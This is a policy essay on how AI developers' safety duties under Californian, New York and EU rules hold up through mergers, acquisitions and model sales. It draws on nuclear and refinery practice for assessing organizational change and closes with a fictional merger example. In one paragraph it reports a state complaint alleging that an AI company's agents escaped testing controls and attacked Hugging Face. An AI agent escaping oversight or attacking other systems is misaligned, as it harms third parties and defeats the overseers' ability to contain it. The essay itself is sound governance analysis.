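The company also keeps its duties when it merges two divisions, but its framework may no longer describe how the company works. If the framework gives an independent safety division the right to recommend against a release, and that division is now part of research, the company has to restore the division's independence or revise the framework.

California's whistleblower rules preserve some access to the board if a reorganization removes the usual route. A large developer must let covered employees report serious dangers anonymously, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. If Calder's merger ended the head of safety's briefings to the board committee, a tester could still get a warning to the directors. But a quarterly report could reach them too late if the launch is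 a week away, and the tester has to know that the channel exists.

Some divisions are separate legal entities. If a company merges one subsidiary into another, the surviving subsidiary generally takes over the other's duties and liabilities under American corporate law. The legal duties remain, but they may pass to people who have never performed them. This would happen if OpenAI merged either of the subsidiaries it has made responsible for legal compliance into another company.

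### A new parent buys the developer

If another company buys Calder's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary, Calder still exists as the company that trained its models, so it still owes the duties that come with them. The parent doesn't normally owe those duties, but its chief executive can now decide whether Calder has the staff and money to comply.

Buying Calder can add to its duties, because the revenue test counts affiliates. Suppose Calder earns $200 million a year. It must report incidents and publish basic information about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If a company that earns $10 billion buys it, their combined revenue makes Calder a large developer, which must publish a framework and follow it. Neither law specifies how to count a parent that wasn't yet an affiliate in the previous year, so it's unclear whether the new duties would start at once. If the parent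 later sells Calder to owners with little other revenue, Calder could fall below the threshold and lose those duties while running the same models.

If xAI continues as a subsidiary, it has its own duties under SB 53, and SpaceX's revenue alone puts xAI well above the revenue threshold. If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, SpaceX would have those duties directly. New York's disclosure rule was not in force when SpaceX bought xAI. From January, a similar purchase would usually require a new filing, because a privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50%, so a takeover would require a new filing but most changes of shareholders would not.

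### A model goes to another company

The gaps are widest if Calder sells only a model. A buyer of assets usually doesn't take on the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to, or unless the sale is really a merger, a continuation of the seller's business under another name, or a fraud on creditors. Calder would remain responsible for its own past violations, but its framework covers Calder's models and would no longer apply to the model after the sale.

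Under SB 53, the buyer is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A company that only runs the purchased model may not qualify, even if it offers the model to millions of people. It could qualify if it trains the model further, since California counts the computing used for the original training and later fine-tuning together. But the law is not clear on whether computing that Calder did counts toward the buyer's total. A buyer that already trains its own frontier models has to comply anyway.

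New York requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but it doesn't specify whether the seller or the buyer files it. The duty falls on large developers, which leaves the same gap as in California. The penalties section is worded more broadly, allowing fines of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates such a model without a required disclosure, and a court might read that to include the buyer.

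Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, adds that the company's duties then cover only the modification. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26, far more than most fine-tuning requires.

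If the buyer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, as the law firm Freshfields explains. That is 30 times lower in this example, so the buyer's legal duties could depend on whether Calder gave it the original figure. The test also doesn't settle what duties a buyer has if it leaves the model unchanged. That buyer fits the Act's definition of a provider poorly because it didn't develop the model or have it developed, and Calder may no longer control the model well enough to keep it safe. The two companies could divide the work by contract, but a regulator might not accept the arrangement.

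### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry this out. That last promise should survive a reorganization better than a list of job titles would, because it requires a company to reassign the work whenever someone leaves.

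The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. Google signed as a company, so moving staff into or out of Google DeepMind doesn't affect its promise. SpaceX didn't sign, and an outsider can't tell whether it considers itself bound by xAI's promise. Inflection AI signed two months after Microsoft hired most of its staff and licensed its models. By then, many of the people who would have carried out Inflection's promise worked for Microsoft, which signed separately.

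A broken promise may have legal consequences if the company misled people. California's Attorney General alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its testing, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. The state is suing under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and the court has yet to rule. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, but not OpenAI OpCo LLC, the subsidiary that OpenAI had made responsible for compliance in California. Assigning compliance to a subsidiary evidently doesn't determine whom the state will sue.

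### From "Google DeepMind" to "Google"

In the February 2025 version of Google's framework, Google DeepMind (2025) gave three examples of bodies that could approve its response to a dangerous model: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how staff carried out the framework. By April 2026 the framework no longer named any of the three, so Google might now be able to abolish one of them without publishing a change to the framework.

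The April version replaces "Google DeepMind" with "Google," so the company can't avoid a commitment by moving a model to another division. But the switch also makes the promise less specific, because readers no longer know which division's leaders to ask about it. The version's changelog doesn't mention the switch.

The new wording may also affect what counts as a release. Google DeepMind defines an internal deployment as one restricted to Google employees. For risks such as biological or cyber misuse, Google has to show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before an external release, but not before an internal deployment. If Google buys another company and its staff become Google employees, giving them a model that has crossed a misuse threshold would no longer be an external release. An acquisition could therefore remove this check even if nobody changed the framework.

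### Whether duties on the company are enough

The case for leaving the duties with the company is that its leaders know best how to divide the work. They can be expected to replace a lost reviewer if the company will have to pay for the failure. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta argued that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Making the company liable puts the cost on the people who can reduce the danger. Rules about particular posts might also discourage useful reorganizations, or lead companies to keep a post on paper after its holder has lost real influence.

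A legal duty on the company is better at settling who is responsible after a disaster than at making sure someone does the safety work beforehand. It prevents harm only if leaders notice the loss of a reviewer in time and the likely penalty is large enough to get their attention. Accident investigators have found that such losses can go unnoticed for years. California's maximum penalty is tiny for a leading developer, although lawsuits could cost far more.

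Critics such as the GovAI researcher want companies to specify who makes each decision, while the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter worried that the AI Office was too small. They backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. Even a very specific framework is of limited use if no regulator has time to check it against the company's actual structure.

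British banking offers a stricter model. Since 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and send regulators a revised one when those responsibilities change significantly. Banks must also take reasonable steps to give a successor the information needed to do the job. A similar rule for AI developers would cover much of what current laws miss when a safety leader leaves, though it wouldn't protect junior testers or stop a company from giving the leader's job to someone with a conflict of interest.

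New York could move in this direction without another law. The office that will administer the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask large developers to report any change in who approves releases, who can stop them, or who runs the tests.

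## How to assess a reorganization for safety before it happens

A company that eliminates a safety post should know what will happen to its duties before a regulator asks. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites try to work this out through management of organizational change, a procedure in which they assess how a planned reorganization could affect safety before carrying it out. The procedure resembles the checks engineers make before altering a plant's equipment.

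The American chemical industry has had a toolkit for assessing the safety of reorganizations since 1998, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association published *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change*. Contra Costa County in California attached it to its own guidance as recently as 2024.

### The steps

HSE's guidance for major hazard sites describes the procedure in some detail. Its main steps are:

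1. Record the present duties. The company lists everyone the change will affect and everything they do, including occasional jobs such as a role in an emergency. A permanent register saves starting again each time.
2. Map each duty to a new holder. Someone compares the old and new lists, looking for duties that nobody will have and for duties that one person would have to perform at the same moment.
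3. Assess workload and competence. The company adds up the hours each person will need, identifies missing skills and arranges training before the change.
4. Plan the transition. Managers make the change in phases and arrange cover. Even a plan to cut staff usually creates extra work while it is under way.
5. Set conditions for going ahead and for pausing. These can include completed training, or a limit on overtime or overdue maintenance. Measurement starts before the change, so that there is something to compare.
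6. Review afterwards. Some effects take six months to a year to appear, and managers should be ready to reverse the change if it proves dangerous.

Mapping works best for routine duties. For emergencies, HSE recommends taking a realistic scenario and checking who would respond to it under the new structure. It also advises involving staff in the assessment, because they know about unwritten arrangements. An independent expert should challenge the result, since managers who are enthusiastic about a plan are poor judges of it.

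The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, has published guidelines with a similar sequence, from the first proposal to a formal close-out. They also cover policy changes, such as a new maintenance budget. *Managing Risks during Organizational Changes* (2016), a talk at one of the center's conferences, explains that assessing a reorganization can be harder than assessing new equipment because many reorganizations come from a demand to cut costs, and acquisitions move quickly.

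### Licence Condition 36

HSE's guidance isn't compulsory in itself, but Britain's nuclear operators must assess their reorganizations as a condition of their licences. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reproduces the rule in *LC 36*, a guide for its inspectors. An operator must classify each change by its importance to safety and document why the change is safe. If ONR orders an operator to halt a reorganization, the operator needs ONR's consent to resume it.

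ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) describes how each operator keeps a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills it needs to stay safe, and compares every proposed change with it. The guide suggests four categories of change.

| Category | Example | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merger of an operator, or a change involving several divisions | Waits for ONR's agreement |
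| 2 | Significant cut to a team with a safety role | Tells ONR at least 20 working days ahead, and waits if ONR decides to review the change |
| 3 | Transfer of responsibilities between departments | Assesses the change and enters it in a register that ONR can inspect |
| 4 | Staff leave at the end of a project | Enters it in the register |

The operator has to choose the category based on what could happen if it planned or carried out the change badly, ignoring any precautions it intends to take. Otherwise a manager could use promised precautions to justify a lower category and avoid the scrutiny that would reveal whether the precautions were adequate.

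ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which an operator divides a large change into small ones that each look harmless. For a complex reorganization, it expects an assessment of the combined risk as well as one for each part. Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry of Defence had lacked an assessment of the combined risk.

Some of the guide's examples could nearly fit an AI developer. In one, a head of safety loses a seat on the board or executive team, so that body no longer gets independent advice. Replacing a manager doesn't normally require an assessment, but it does if several people in one area are replaced at once or if their responsibilities also change.

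ONR expects to use its power to halt a change only rarely. The power probably matters most because it gives operators a reason to raise their plans early, while the plans are still easy to change.

### The American recommendation that stayed open

In March 2007, in response to the explosion at Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended a similar requirement for the United States. It asked the workplace regulator OSHA to amend its process safety standard to require a review of any organizational change that might affect process safety. The recommendation covers mergers and reorganizations, changes in staffing or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical processing companies assessed organizational changes under their procedures for managing change.

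OSHA replied that its standard already covered such changes and offered to send its regional administrators a memorandum saying so. On 25 July 2013, the CSB rated the reply an "unacceptable response". A memorandum is easier to withdraw than a regulation. The CSB also doubted that OSHA's interpretation would survive a legal challenge, because the standard lists changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities but doesn't mention staff or mergers. A company that OSHA penalized could argue that it had no fair warning.

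The recommendation was the last of the investigation's 26 still open in March 2025, when the CSB published a digest for the explosion's 20th anniversary, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Issues 20th Anniversary Report on BP Texas City Refinery Disaster* (2025). The blog suggested that the CSB accept that the two agencies disagree and close the recommendation as a failure.

### California's refinery rule

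The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, adopted in 2017, requires a refinery to complete a written assessment before it reduces staffing, lowers the grade of its employees, changes the length of shifts or increases an employee's responsibilities by 15% or more. The rule applies to changes that last more than 90 days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response.

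The refinery must first update the affected job descriptions. A team that includes employees then considers factors such as fatigue, experience and the time each task takes. The refinery manager must certify that the assessment is accurate, and the company must tell everyone who might be affected before making the change.

The rule is narrower than the CSB's recommendation in one respect, because a merger or budget cut doesn't trigger an assessment unless it leads to one of the listed changes. A new reporting line might not trigger one. At Texas City, the rule would probably have covered the decisions to give one operator more units, but not necessarily the closure of Amoco's central safety group in Chicago.

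The rule is also weak on follow-up. Refineries must implement the recommendations of six kinds of safety review or justify rejecting them, but organizational change assessments aren't among the six. A California refinery might therefore be able to ignore good recommendations, as BP did at Texas City.

Employees' role in these assessments has been contentious. The Western States Petroleum Association, a trade group, sued over the rule in 2019 and dropped its cases in 2024 after a settlement. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) would have kept the requirement for assessments but let a refinery meet its duty to involve employees by giving notice and considering their views. It would also have removed unions' automatic right to choose who takes part. The state's standards board rejected the changes in September 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's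 *California Board Rejects Changes to Refinery Worker Safety Rules* (2026).

### Whether assessments prevent harm

Good evidence that these assessments prevent accidents is hard to find, partly because major accidents are rare. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1 in 500 chance of a major accident every year. On average, they would have two accidents in ten years. If assessments halved the risk, the average would fall to one, and nobody could tell that difference from luck.

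In at least one clear case, an assessment changed a decision. *Organisational Change* (Braben and Morris, 2019) describes a Lincolnshire factory where the company Cristal made titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Managers wanted to combine two operators' jobs, and the employees they consulted agreed. The assessment found that one person could do both jobs in steady conditions. But in some situations that person would have had to be in two parts of the plant at once and would have responded late to certain dangers, so Cristal dropped the plan.

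Both people who described the case had worked on Cristal's assessment system, so they had reason to choose a flattering example. No one can know whether the combined job would have led to an accident. But the case shows that an assessment can find a danger that the affected staff had missed.

Other evidence is less direct. Human Factors 101 quotes the Longford commission as saying that the assessment Esso skipped might have exposed weaknesses in operators' knowledge and training. The same former inspector recalls that HSE issued enforcement notices over organizational changes in several cases. In California, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports significant safety improvements at refineries under the 2017 rule, but that rule also requires hazard analyses and reviews of how equipment deteriorates, so the improvements can't be attributed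 to organizational assessments.

A more practical study would count lost safety duties instead of accidents. Six months after a reorganization, researchers could ask staff who now performs each duty, then compare companies that assessed the change beforehand with similar ones that didn't. Lost duties should be far more common than accidents, so a few dozen reorganizations might be enough to show a large effect.

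### Late paperwork, secrecy and delay

The most damaging criticism is that managers often fill in the assessment forms after they have made the decision. Cristal had an assessment system from 2007, but by its 2016 review, staff were doing the paperwork afterwards, if they did it at all. Many thought the system was there to make sure new employees got laptops. The site was also changing so quickly that managers lost sight of the change-control procedure.

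Cristal's next version began with 12 screening questions for every change, such as whether it affected a safety-critical role. If all the answers were no, the change needed no further assessment. Otherwise, the personnel department processed the change only after a manager had entered the resulting actions in the site's tracking system. Cristal also counted the changes that had bypassed the procedure. This design is sensible because it keeps the paperwork short for harmless changes and makes it harder to move people without an assessment. Guidance can still be long. For example, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) has 81 pages.

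Secrecy is a harder problem, especially before a merger. A good assessment needs information from the people whose jobs may change, and they are often the last to hear about the plan. When Cristal introduced an electronic form in 2012 that anyone could read, managers became careful about what they wrote in it. ONR acknowledges that consulting staff can be a sensitive matter but thinks many assessments will be inadequate without it.

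A company could identify duties in two stages. A small group bound by confidentiality could use the register to map the written duties before the announcement. Managers could then announce the merger several weeks before it takes effect and use that time to ask staff about unwritten duties. But staff would worry about their jobs during those weeks, and some might leave. HSE advises keeping such uncertainty short, so the second stage should probably take weeks rather than months.

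Delay is a fair objection too. The nuclear industry's 20 working days would take up two-thirds of a six-week release cycle. Delay can also be dangerous if the present structure isn't working, for example because two divisions disagree about who should fix a known flaw. Cristal's form addressed this by including a question about the risks of not making the change. A developer could also make an urgent change temporarily, with a set end date, and assess it before making it permanent.

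### A merger during a launch review

Suppose a developer called Calder has two laboratories, North and South, each with its own safety staff. North has built a model that Calder plans to release on 1 June, and the review council wants a second round of safeguard tests by 20 May. Calder intends to merge the laboratories on 1 May. In early April, a small team lists eight safety duties and compares who holds each one now with who would hold it under the draft plan.

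| Duty | Holder now | Holder in the draft plan |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous biology | North's biology testers | The same testers |
| Test for cyber abilities | South's cyber testers | The same testers |
| Run the second round of safeguard tests | North's lead tester | The same person |
| Write the combined evidence report | North's safety manager | The same person |
| Chair the review council | North's head of safety | Head of the merged laboratory |
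| Brief the board committee | South's head of safety | The merged laboratory's head of safety |
| Follow up questions from outside testers | A coordinator at South, informally | Nobody |
| Withdraw a model in an emergency | South's operations manager, for both laboratories | Nobody |

Calder would have had trouble finding either gap on an organization chart. The coordinator's work on outside testers' questions isn't in any job description, and the team learns of it only by interviewing her. Three of those questions are still open, including one about a possible way around the biology safeguards of the model under review. The team finds the other gap by working through a scenario in which users defeat the safeguards at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Everyone at North says they would phone South's operations manager, but the plan eliminates that post as a duplicate.

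A third problem, found in the workload check, is that the lead tester would have 55 hours of work a week. She still has the second round of tests, which will take 30 hours, and the plan adds 15 hours of combining the laboratories' test software and 10 of training new colleagues. She would remain formally responsible for the tests but would probably finish them late or do them badly.

The plan also gives the council a chair who has a stake in the model under review. Procedures for chemical plants focus mainly on whether the person taking over a job can do it. An AI developer should also ask whether that person has a stake in the result.

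Calder doesn't have to abandon the merger. It appoints the new head on 1 May as planned, but makes these changes:

- The safety manager takes over the outside testers' questions, and the council gets an answer to the one about the biology safeguards before it makes a recommendation.
- The operations manager stays until a named successor has carried out a practice withdrawal.
- The lead tester does nothing but the second round of tests until it is finished.
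- North's head of safety chairs the council until it has dealt with this model.
- The testers' move and the job cuts wait until 8 June. They wait longer if the tests aren't finished or the practice withdrawal fails.

Calder pays a few salaries for more than five extra weeks and waits longer for the benefits of a combined test team. In November, it repeats the practice withdrawal and asks staff separately who holds each of the eight duties. If their answers differ, the merger still needs work.

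The assessment gives the council the test results and the outside testers' warning in time to consider them, though the council could still make the wrong decision about the model. Without the assessment, Calder might have released the model on 1 June while nobody was following up a known question about its safeguards.

### What AI developers do now

No AI developer appears to have published an assessment like this for any of its reorganizations. Google, Meta and OpenAI have explained the purpose of some changes, but they haven't released a list of who held each safety duty before and after. They may have made such lists privately. Google denied that moving its responsibility team would affect its safety programs, but the denial would be more convincing if Google had published even a summary of how it reached that conclusion.

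The AI rules in the EU, California and New York don't explicitly require a safety assessment before a reorganization. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires a company to reassess its safety framework when something may have undermined it. But a company that hasn't assessed a reorganization may have no reason to think that the reorganization has undermined its framework.

Copying the nuclear rule in full would be difficult. ONR knows much about which posts a nuclear site needs, whereas AI developers are still working out what their safety staff should do. No AI regulator under these laws can halt a reorganization, so for now a developer would assess itself, under the same pressures that led it to reorganize.

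A developer could start with the register of duties, which requires no new law and doesn't reveal any plans. The register would list each duty's holder, a deputy and any unfinished work. It would be useful even without a reorganization, because people also resign, fall ill and change jobs.
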